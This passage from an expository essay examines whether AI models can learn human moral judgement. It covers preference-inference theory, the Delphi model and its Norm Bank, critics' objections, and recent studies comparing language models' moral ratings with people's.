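Going from pepperoni to mushroom lowers the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so the first member vetoes it. Going from either topping to both lowers neither member's utility, so the committee accepts it. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided they aren't circular.

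The same structure could occur in moral decisions. Suppose a hospital plans to give a kidney to the patient who has waited longest, and someone proposes giving it to a patient who would gain more years of life. A person who cares about both waiting time and years gained might reject the change, but might also have rejected the reverse change if the hospital had planned to give the kidney to the second patient. The kidney studies couldn't detect this, because they asked people to choose between two patients with neither as the default.

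Representing a person's preferences as a committee doesn't establish that their mind contains separate agents. A single process that favours the current state would make the same choices. Wentworth also leaves out uncertainty and assumes that choices aren't random, whereas people's answers about kidneys varied from day to day. One reader objected that a unanimous committee seems to fit an unusually unified mind, and that groups of subsystems may struggle for control in most people. Another replied that unanimity needn't be literal, as long as some subsystems are strong enough to block a decision.

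Other versions of the argument start from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and, in some versions, acts to make its predictions come true. This makes beliefs hard to separate from goals. A person who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that bring failure about, and a model that infers goals from behaviour would infer that they wanted to fail. But the theory may be unnecessary to the argument, since values are already hard to infer from behaviour under ordinary theories of utility. It may not even support the argument, because some versions can reproduce the behaviour of a perfect utility maximiser and so predict nothing different about human choices.

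If the mind consists of agents with their own utility functions, a machine could try to learn each function and look for a compromise that is fair to all of them. But it would first need to identify the agents and decide how much each should count, and the person's choices alone may not be enough to do either.

It is unclear how much inner conflict matters in practice. People are often fairly consistent about narrow matters such as trading shares for money, but much less consistent when they trade money against free time or friendship. Kidney choices involve several competing considerations, so some conflict would be unsurprising. Participants answered more slowly when they went against their usual choice, which is consistent with a struggle between subsystems but equally consistent with a single process comparing two patients whose scores are close.

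A predictive network can learn that people tend to keep the current plan, without representing any committee, if it receives that plan as an input. The committee argument does count against summarising a person with one fixed score per option, as the simplest Bradley-Terry models do.

### Which part is value and which is error?

The second argument applies even if a person has a single, consistent set of values. People make mistakes, so their choices reflect both what they value and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

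They describe a person with a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

π = p(R).

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy π.

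Suppose someone always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. They may prefer patients with more dependents and choose accordingly, prefer patients with fewer dependents and always choose against that preference, or have no preference between the patients and follow a habit. All three explanations predict every choice correctly, so observing more choices of this kind cannot distinguish them.

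The second explanation seems absurd, and scientists would normally reject it in favour of a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, and the two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

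The habit explanation is also very short, because it needs only the behaviour and an empty reward function, and so is the explanation that the person is perfectly rational and values exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such explanations are about as simple as any, given a reasonable programming language. They also argue, with examples but no proof, that a realistic explanation is more complex, because it must specify which biases people have and how strong they are in each situation.

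The push case shows why this matters for moral judgement. In the earlier example with invented numbers, saving five people at the cost of one was worth +4 and pushing a man was worth −10, so the person rejected the push. One researcher might count the aversion to pushing as one of the person's values, while another might call it a bias that stops the person from acting on a concern for saving lives. Both would predict the same verdict on every case, because they use the same numbers and formula. But a machine that acted on the person's values would push the man only if it used the second researcher's account of them.

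The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of physics that make identical predictions. Physicists can use either one, because the choice makes no practical difference. Two accounts of a person's preferences may also make identical predictions, but they can lead to very different results if a machine tries to satisfy them. In a comment on the post, a reader gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps the person wants coffee, or perhaps they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, a machine might decide that people really want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it, since they would probably want more after trying it.

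People can tell each other's values from each other's mistakes, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. A machine would need such assumptions too, even if it asked people what they want, because answering is also behaviour. A person's description of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so the machine has to assume something about when answers are reliable.

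The Bradley-Terry formula already makes an assumption of this kind. It treats mistakes as random and more common when two options are close in value, so the option a person chooses more often is treated as the one they value more. A systematic bias violates this assumption. For example, if people tend to favour whichever patient appears first, a model that doesn't account for position will assign that patient a higher value.

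Evidence from inside the brain might narrow the range of planners. Wentworth imagines a future AI that reads a person's preferences from a complete brain scan, and he expects it to find several competing optimisers rather than one. Such a scan might show that two processes produced a verdict, but we would need a further assumption to say that one expressed the person's values and the other interfered.

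Armstrong and Mindermann start from an observer who can predict a person's behaviour perfectly. That observer can predict the person's moral verdicts but still doesn't know what the person values. So a network could in principle match every moral verdict someone gives without modelling their mind, but working out what they would want if they made no mistakes requires assumptions about how their mind works. Real models have data on only some of a person's choices, and two accounts that fit those choices equally well may predict different choices next. Assumptions about the mind can therefore still improve predictions when data are scarce, as Kim's assumption about groups did for the Moral Machine.

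## Training a network on written moral verdicts

The Moral Machine and kidney models received each case as a list of features. A network trained on written verdicts receives only a sentence or a short story, so it has to infer from the wording which facts matter. The best-known network of this kind is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in 2021. Delphi is an end-to-end model, with no separate parts for harm, intention or rules. If it predicts people's verdicts well, that is some evidence that a flexible learner doesn't need those parts.

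### From ETHICS to the Norm Bank

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released an early collection of written verdicts, ETHICS, in 2020. Its five sections cover justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the commonsense section, a character describes something they did, either in one or two sentences written by a crowdworker or in a longer post from Reddit. The collection deliberately leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* A high score on ETHICS therefore shows agreement with people mainly on uncontroversial cases.

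Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they built by combining the short commonsense cases from ETHICS with three larger or more specialised collections.

| Source | Contents | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Crowdworkers' rules of thumb, such as that running a blender at 5am is rude | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
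| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short accounts of clearly acceptable or unacceptable acts | 20,948 |

Scruples adds 28,296 comparisons between two acts, bringing the total to about 1.7 million, but the researchers left these comparisons out of their main evaluation.

The total number of examples is much larger than the number of separate judgements people made. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, and the researchers turned each into about five examples on average. They took the action from a rule, wrote it as a statement and as a question, and made longer versions that included the situation. For instance, "Change plans if there's a good reason" also became "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?", with "It's okay" as the answer to both. They also reversed rules to make yes-or-no examples. Delphi learned to agree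 that it's okay to turn down a trip you don't want to go on, and to disagree that doing so is wrong. The researchers also made small changes of grammar, such as "ate pizza" for "eating pizza", to try to keep the wording from affecting the answer.

### Rawls's procedure as a rationale

Jiang and colleagues justify this method with a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls. He suggested presenting many moral situations to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements. A theorist would then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called "explications", and apply them to new situations. Rawls never carried out the proposal.

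The researchers give two reasons for starting from examples. First, programs had struggled to apply abstract rules to real situations, where rules against lying and against hurting a loved one may conflict. Second, scientists who chose the rules would impose their own values on the system.

Delphi carries out only part of Rawls's plan. It collects judgements and extends them to new cases, but it produces no principles that anyone could read and dispute. Any patterns it has learned are in the network's weights.

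### From a description to a verdict

Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. An earlier project had fine-tuned T5-11B on questions about everyday physical and social situations to produce UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about three days. They expected its everyday knowledge to help, since judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. But starting from UNICORN instead of T5-11B raised accuracy on the main task only from 93.3% to 93.5%, so T5-11B either already had most of the relevant knowledge or learned it from the Norm Bank.

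Delphi labels a described act as good, discretionary (up to the individual) or bad, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". It responds to a statement such as "women cannot be scientists" by agreeing or disagreeing, and also adds a phrase.

Delphi outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". A kind purpose is therefore not always enough for a favourable verdict. But a simple weighted sum could give the same answers. With invented numbers, if killing a bear counts as −2, saving a child as +3 and pleasing a child as +1, the totals are −2, +1 and −1.

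Delphi has learned, without being given a rule about it, that when it's okay to ignore a phone call depends on who is calling. It says that ignoring the boss is wrong during working hours and okay outside them, while ignoring a friend is okay during working hours and rude outside them. Adding separate scores for the caller and the time can't produce these verdicts. Suppose the boss scores b, the friend f, working hours d and other hours o, and that a negative total means bad and a positive total means acceptable. Then b + d and f + o must be negative, while b + o and f + d must be positive. But each pair adds up to b + f + d + o, which can't be both negative and positive.

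### Results on held-out cases

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the main results in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They compared Delphi with general language models that had not been fine-tuned on the Norm Bank.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 75.2% |
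| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Delphi | – | 92.8% |

The table's scores for Delphi and GPT-3 measure different things. Delphi's 92.8% is the average of two results from the earlier preprint, 91.2% for described acts and 94.3% for statements. Each is the share of Delphi's phrases that a majority of three crowdworkers found plausible. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average rate at which its labels matched the recorded ones. When the researchers scored Delphi's labels the same way, it got 93.5% for described acts and 98.0% for statements, so the difference in scoring doesn't explain its lead over GPT-3.

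The 93.5% accuracy was measured with "good" and "discretionary" merged into one label. With all three labels, Delphi's accuracy on described acts was 80.4%, and about two-thirds of its errors came from confusing these two. Merging them is reasonable because the line between them is often unclear, as with eating an apple, but it also makes the task easier. Always giving the most common answer scores 66.1% with two labels and 40.6% with three.

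Some of Delphi's advantage probably comes from learning how the Norm Bank's answers are written. GPT-3 improved by 7.6 points when the prompt contained 30 examples instead of 3. The extra 27 examples can't teach a model much about morality, but they can show it what kind of answer the test requires. GPT-3.5 did much worse than Delphi on this test, although its ratings of other scenarios correlated closely with people's.

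All the general models in this comparison are old. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and the results don't show how a current model would do, with or without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training doesn't enable a language model to fully predict human moral judgement, but their results support this only for the models they tested.

### How much data, and what kind

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on only 0.1% of its data, or roughly 1,400 examples. Training on the full set, a thousand times larger, raised accuracy to 93.2%, which cut the errors by about half.

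The network trained on Moral Machine choices needed about 100,000 decisions to outperform a simple choice model. It had no prior training, whereas Delphi's base model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it presumably about people praising, blaming and excusing each other. The 1,400 verdicts may have mostly taught Delphi how to use what it had already learned. Delphi is therefore a good test of a flexible learner, but not of one that learns morality only from its training verdicts.

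The kind of training example also affected accuracy. Jiang and colleagues separated simple descriptions, such as "ignoring", from composed ones, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", by searching for words that usually add context, such as "from", "if" and "while". The published paper reports 87.1% accuracy after training on simple descriptions alone and 89.7% after training on a mixture of both, although the mixture was only a seventh of the size.

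This suggests that a network learns how context changes a verdict by training on verdicts given in context. However, only about 7% of the Norm Bank's training descriptions are simple, so the mixture was also more like the test set, which may explain some of the 2.6-point gain.

### New situations

Held-out cases from the Norm Bank come from the same sources and conversion process as the training cases. For a harder test, the researchers wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple acts. Delphi was correct on 88.7% of them. GPT-3 was correct on 75.4% with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty. The published paper reports Delphi's lead as 16.1 points, but that is its lead over the weaker GPT-3 result. Its lead over the better one is 13.3 points.

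GPT-3's verdict tended to stay the same as details were added. GPT-3 and Delphi both gave a negative verdict on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's changed for someone living in the middle of nowhere. When an added detail changed people's verdict, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, and by the right amount in 74.5% of cases. These results are better evidence of sensitivity to context than the Norm Bank score, though Delphi's developers also wrote the situations.

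Training on the Norm Bank also helped with other moral questions. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi, T5-11B and UNICORN on 100 examples from each of the five sections of ETHICS. Delphi was more accurate than the other two models on every section, by between 2.5% and 100.9% in relative terms.

### Where Delphi failed

The public demonstration was a less controlled test of Delphi. Visitors entered more than four million queries, and Delphi made some mistakes that people would rarely make. For example, it gave a neutral answer to "mass genocide for greater good". The researchers mention "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as another difficult query. Queries that set an enormous harm against a vague or trivial benefit are rare in the Norm Bank, presumably because people seldom need to ask about them. A person can compare the harms with the benefits without having met the case before,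 and a separate process for weighing outcomes would supply that sort of reasoning.

Delphi's verdicts on unlawful acts could also be too mild. It gave the same verdict, "it's rude", for mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour and for ignoring a friend's phone call.

To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been factual, since people in North Korea, for instance, lack many of these rights in practice.

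This test compares Delphi with the Declaration, not with people's answers, so it can't show whether Delphi predicts people's judgements badly or accurately reproduces their prejudices. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to use the system, but it does matter for deciding whether the network has learned human moral judgement.

Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It distinguished France, where a kiss on the cheek is a normal greeting, from Vietnam, where it is rude. But it called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it offensive. Most of the crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank were educated white Americans, and much of the material came from Reddit, whose users tend to be young and male.

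### Critics and replies

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) responded to the first version of the Delphi preprint. They don't deny that a network could learn to predict verdicts. They write that if Delphi generalised well, its answers should resemble a poll of the population that supplied its data, but they object to treating those answers as anything more than that.

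They also argue that many of the verdicts aren't moral ones. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is medical advice. Its answer to drinking coffee as a Mormon is "you shouldn't", which reports a religious rule. Even "should I do my homework?" can be a question about rules, goals or wishes. Jiang and colleagues reply that they included both moral norms and social conventions because psychologists have found no coherent line between them. This is a fair defence of including rudeness, but not of including allergies. A score that mixes moral, medical and religious verdicts doesn't measure how accurate Delphi is on the moral ones.

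Another objection concerns averaging people's verdicts. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Errors in the guesses could cancel out because the ox had a true weight, but a moral question has no such measurable answer. The majority view may also be unjust. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe, and point out that societies have changed their moral views through argument and dissent. An average can still describe what people currently think, though a single label hides disagreement. Jiang and colleagues later partly addressed this problem by collecting five verdicts on each of a set of difficult queries and separately reporting the queries that split the annotators.

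The critics mainly argue that Delphi prescribes behaviour, whatever its makers intend. "You shouldn't" tells someone what to do, and they say a program that answers this way about any situation acts as a moral authority that nobody can argue with or hold responsible. The Delphi researchers say they aim only to describe people's judgements, not endorse them. They warned visitors to the website not to use the answers as advice, and the 2025 paper says Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide. Both sides seem partly right. The training data describe opinions, but the answers leave out whose opinions they are. "Most of the Americans we asked would call this rude" would be more accurate than "it's rude".

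Talat and colleagues also complained that computer scientists were working without experts in ethics. Later versions added a philosopher, Regina Rini, as a coauthor, and the final paper added Sydney Levine, the psychologist behind the universalization studies. The first version had repeatedly called its data diverse, while the final paper describes the Norm Bank as the judgements of particular participants.

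### Two experiments with top-down constraints

Rawls came to think that collecting judgements wasn't enough, because people share prejudices. In 1971 he argued that ethics must "work from both ends", using principles to correct judgements and judgements to correct principles. Jiang and colleagues follow him in recommending that learned models be combined with constraints chosen by people, and they tried two ways of doing this.

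The first, Delphi+, was still a network trained on verdicts, and the researchers constrained it only through their choice of training data. They selected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, most of them about gender, race or other social identities, and had at least three people check Delphi's answer to each. They then trained a new model on the corrected answers and the Norm Bank. Disagreement with the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the statements were worded with "should". Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed.

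The second experiment, Delphi-Hybrid, added explicit reasoning. For "shooting a bear to save your child", the program:

1. splits the description into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and uses GPT-3 to write paraphrases;
2. gets Delphi's verdict on the original, each paraphrase and each part;
3. uses another language model, COMET, to infer what the person probably wanted and what will happen, and applies rules to the result;
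4. marks which verdicts conflict, drops some of them to reduce the conflict, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten principles, which include not killing, not causing pain and not deceiving. One rule returns "neutral" if the inferences point more strongly to protecting someone than to killing. The final verdict on shooting the bear is neutral.

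To choose which verdicts to keep, the program maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢ is 1 if it keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the weight of that verdict. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the program drops at least one of the two and 0 if it keeps both. Delphi's verdicts on the original description and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and its verdicts on the parts and the results of the rules have a weight of 1.

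In a simplified version of the genocide query, Delphi's verdict on the original wording is neutral, but its verdicts on two paraphrases and the verdicts of two rules are negative. If the neutral verdict conflicts with each of the other four, keeping all five scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the neutral verdict scores 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, plus 4 for the resolved conflicts, for a total of 12. The program therefore drops it and returns "negative".

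Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on a set of strongly charged queries that visitors had entered and that were difficult for Delphi. It was 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary cases from the Norm Bank. The researchers call this loss minimal, but if Delphi's accuracy on those cases was about 93%, as in the other tests, the error rate rose from about 7% to 9%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rules. In the simplified example, Delphi's three verdicts alone favoured "negative" by two to one. Asking the network the same question in several ways may correct many odd answers without any moral principles. However, the hybrid lets a person see which verdicts and rules led to an answer, and change a rule that seems wrong. Other researchers have combined language models with psychological theories instead of a philosopher's list.

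### Does Delphi support the case for a simple learner?

Delphi shows that a network without parts designed for specific tasks can predict many everyday verdicts from text alone, including some that depend on how two facts combine. Training it on more verdicts improved its predictions, but adding a stage of everyday reasoning barely helped. Both results favour the view that a flexible learner needs examples more than it needs designed parts. They don't rule out that the network formed specialised parts of its own during training.

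The researchers prefer hybrids mainly because they want to correct biases and make the system easier to inspect. Those are good reasons to build a hybrid, but they have little to do with predicting people's verdicts, so the preference is weak evidence against this view. A rule that removes a common prejudice could even make the predictions worse if the people being predicted share it.

The difficult queries are more relevant because people's verdicts are the standard there. The hybrid did better on them and worse on familiar cases, which would fit the idea that explicit structure helps most where training examples are scarce. But the same pattern could also appear if Delphi had seen too few queries of that kind. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training Delphi on several thousand more such queries, then checking on new ones whether the rules still improve its predictions.

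## How closely general language models match human ratings

Delphi learned from about 1.7 million examples of moral verdicts. General language models such as GPT-4 are not trained specifically to predict them, although their developers train them to write answers that people approve of. Researchers test these models by putting a case in the prompt and asking for a rating. If the ratings match people's, a flexible learner may need only a very large amount of ordinary text to reproduce human moral judgement. The match looks excellent on some tests and poor on others, depending on how researchers measure it and how familiar the cases are.

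### Early results

In 2023, Dillion and others compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with ratings people had given in earlier psychology studies, and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios included good acts as well as bad ones ranging from yelling at a server to harming someone. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, the correlation held across ages and genders, and some researchers concluded that language models could replace human participants in structured tasks of this kind.

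The agreement across groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Young and old people both think that seriously harming someone is worse than yelling at a server. A model that gets such comparisons right will correlate well with both groups even if it misses every difference between them.

The match was also less clear in hard cases. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, asked language models to choose between two actions. In clear cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, the models tended to choose as people would. In ambiguous cases, such as a relative's request for help to die, most models were uncertain, though a few large commercial ones shared definite preferences. Models have continued to agree with people in fairly clear cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, several models agreed closely with the majority of human annotators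 on 500 items derived from ETHICS.

### Right order, wrong distances

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a study by Matthew Grizzard and others. They compared the average ratings that 940 people gave 60 situations with ratings from two OpenAI models, the older text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The correlations were high, but the ratings clearly differed in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

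The models also often gave different situations the same score. One used 9 different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, because averaging many people's answers produces fractions even if each person uses only a few whole numbers. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, which averaging doesn't explain.

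The exaggeration also appears in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, where Sarah Schröder and colleagues collected new ratings for 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 study. The scale ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, correlated with people's at 0.99. But in the published averages, the model's rating was further from neutral than people's on 29 of the 30 scenarios, and the average gap was 0.9 points.

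Much of this gap is easy to correct. Multiplying the model's ratings by three-quarters would reduce the average gap to about 0.4 points. However, a researcher would need some human ratings to find the right multiplier, and no multiplier can separate two acts that the model rated the same.

The choice of scenarios also made a correlation of 0.99 easy to reach. People's average rating for each of the 30 scenarios was either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A program that answered +1 for every good act and −1 for every bad act would also have had a correlation of 0.99 with those averages. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini can tell good acts from bad ones, but gives little evidence about whether the model ranks two bad acts as people do.

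### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models did well because the scenarios were close to their training data, or even part of it. They argue that we can expect a language model to handle new text that is worded like its training text, but not new text that resembles it only in meaning. To test this, they changed the meaning of each of the 30 scenarios a great deal while keeping the wording almost the same.

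The study randomly assigned people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, and kept the answers of 374 who passed an attention check. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Each model received the same instructions as the participants, along with some example ratings, and answered every query ten times.

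Here are six of the scenarios, with the average ratings before and after the change:

| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon → running in it, in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
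| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

In the first four, people changed their ratings by more than three points, while the model's ratings hardly changed. The last two are exceptions. GPT-4o-mini did rate killing rats as less bad than killing cats, and it changed its rating for the classmate's notes more than people did. Across all 30 scenarios, its average gap from people's ratings rose from 0.9 to 2.8 points.

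The correlations fell for every model:

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated with people's at 0.53, but its ratings of the *original* scenarios correlated with people's ratings of the reworded ones at 0.52. A program that ignored the changes would therefore have done about as well. Llama's correlation was 0.64 when it rated the reworded scenarios and 0.55 when its ratings of the originals were used instead, so the new wording helped it somewhat. Centaur did no better than Llama, which suggests that training on human responses to other experiments didn't help with this one.

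### How much the rewording test shows

Some of the new scenarios are strange. In one, a person closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and in another a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. A reader could reasonably take these for typos and rate what the writer probably meant. People and models were both told that odd wording was not a mistake, but a model trained to be helpful may still correct it. Such corrections can't explain the results for the prisoners or the marathon, though, because those sentences are ordinary.

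People also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, with the standard deviation of their ratings rising from about 1.6 to 2.2. But roughly 187 people rated each version, so the standard error of each average was about 0.16 points. Chance differences in who answered can't explain gaps of three or four points.

The correlations fell partly because people's average ratings for the reworded scenarios were closer to neutral. A correlation usually falls when the ratings cover a narrower range, even if the model's errors stay the same size. Here the errors also tripled, so the narrower range explains only part of the fall.

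The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-3.5 was already old, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024. None of them works through a case at length before answering, as many later models do. Results also varied among the four models. When Schröder and colleagues compared how closely ratings of the original and reworded scenarios matched, they found no significant difference between people and either Llama or Centaur after correcting for multiple tests. A second test, which fitted lines through the ratings, did find a difference for both. The study is therefore good evidence that ratings from these models, especially the two from OpenAI, often didn't reflect a change in meaning. It doesn't establish a limit on language models in general or show how a current model would do.

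Anyone repeating the test should write new scenarios, since later models may have trained on the published ones. It would also help to leave out the strange sentences and to include more acts that people find only mildly good or bad.

### One dilemma in several versions

Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning and found that the ratings stayed the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) instead kept the moral conflict the same, changed how the story was told or the question was asked, and counted how often the verdict changed.

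One study used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It used posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. Another language model rewrote each post in eleven ways, and two people who checked 100 of the rewritten posts agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then chose whether to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information.

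| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (asking the same question again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Added remarks, such as that friends took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions in a separate field instead of with the story | 22.5% |
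| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Small edits changed no more verdicts than asking the models again did, so most details that should make no difference did not affect the verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view changed more verdicts, particularly in the third person, where 27.3% changed. But the retellings also dropped the forum's style and vocabulary, so the point of view may not be the only cause.

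The 55% figure is probably too high. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, and another language model inferred which verdict it implied. When two people did this for 100 answers, they agreed only 66% of the time. But the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when the models weren't asked for a verdict, and that drop seems too large to be explained by errors in inferring verdicts. A model that seems as strict as people in a test may be much more lenient in an ordinary conversation.

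In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the four blamed him. People might also react badly to someone who seems so sure of himself, so the change in verdicts may not be a sign of instability.

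Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the different versions to people, so their figures can't show that language models are less stable than people. People aren't perfectly stable either, as the repeated questions about kidney patients showed. To make the comparison, researchers would have to give some people the original posts and others the retellings, then compare the majority verdicts.

Even without a human comparison, the effects of changing the instructions are a reason to trust any score for agreement with people less. Moving the instructions adds no information about the dilemma, yet it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. A researcher who used only one version of the prompt might therefore rank two models in the wrong order. Four models designed to reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

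### Irrelevant stories

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, irrelevant story before each moral question. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a bad smell.

The idea came from two experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Critics have questioned the validity of this kind of research, and the two experiments measured helping rather than moral verdicts. Shaw and colleagues collected no human answers of their own, so the experiments give only a rough idea of what a human-like result would be.

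The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, a very small model by current standards. In cases with a clearly right answer, an unpleasant story reduced its probability of choosing that answer by over 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories also made this model do worse. Across all the models, the difference between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most a little over 10 points. So most of the drop seems to come from adding any text to the prompt, not from the story's mood.

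Mood mattered more on questions from the Norm Bank, the collection that Delphi learned from. Qwen3-4B, another small model, was over 15 points more likely to call an act wrong when given an unpleasant story than when given a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect on the Norm Bank questions or the Reddit posts, but unpleasant stories did affect its answers when it had to choose an action in a clear case.

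These results suggest that irrelevant moods are mainly a problem for small models, though one large model is too few to be sure. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting it reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### Context that matters to people

Some changes of context should affect a moral judgement. For example, a person who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether such changes affect language models the way they affect people.

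They started with 302 dilemmas in which one of the two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They then added up to three kinds of context:

- consequences, which spell out the good that breaking the rule would do;
- emotion, such as the victims' terrified screams;
- relationships, for example by making the hostages members of the reader's own family.

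They tested 22 models and averaged each one's answers over several wordings of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. This averaging makes it less likely that the results come from formatting effects like those van Nuenen and Sachdeva found. All three kinds of context made the models more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People changed their choices by about as much as the models did, but the factors ranked differently. Relationships had the largest effect on people, at 12.2 points, followed by emotion at 10.5 and consequences at 8.3. On average, consequences had the largest effect on the models and relationships the smallest. There were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which emotion and relationships had stronger effects.

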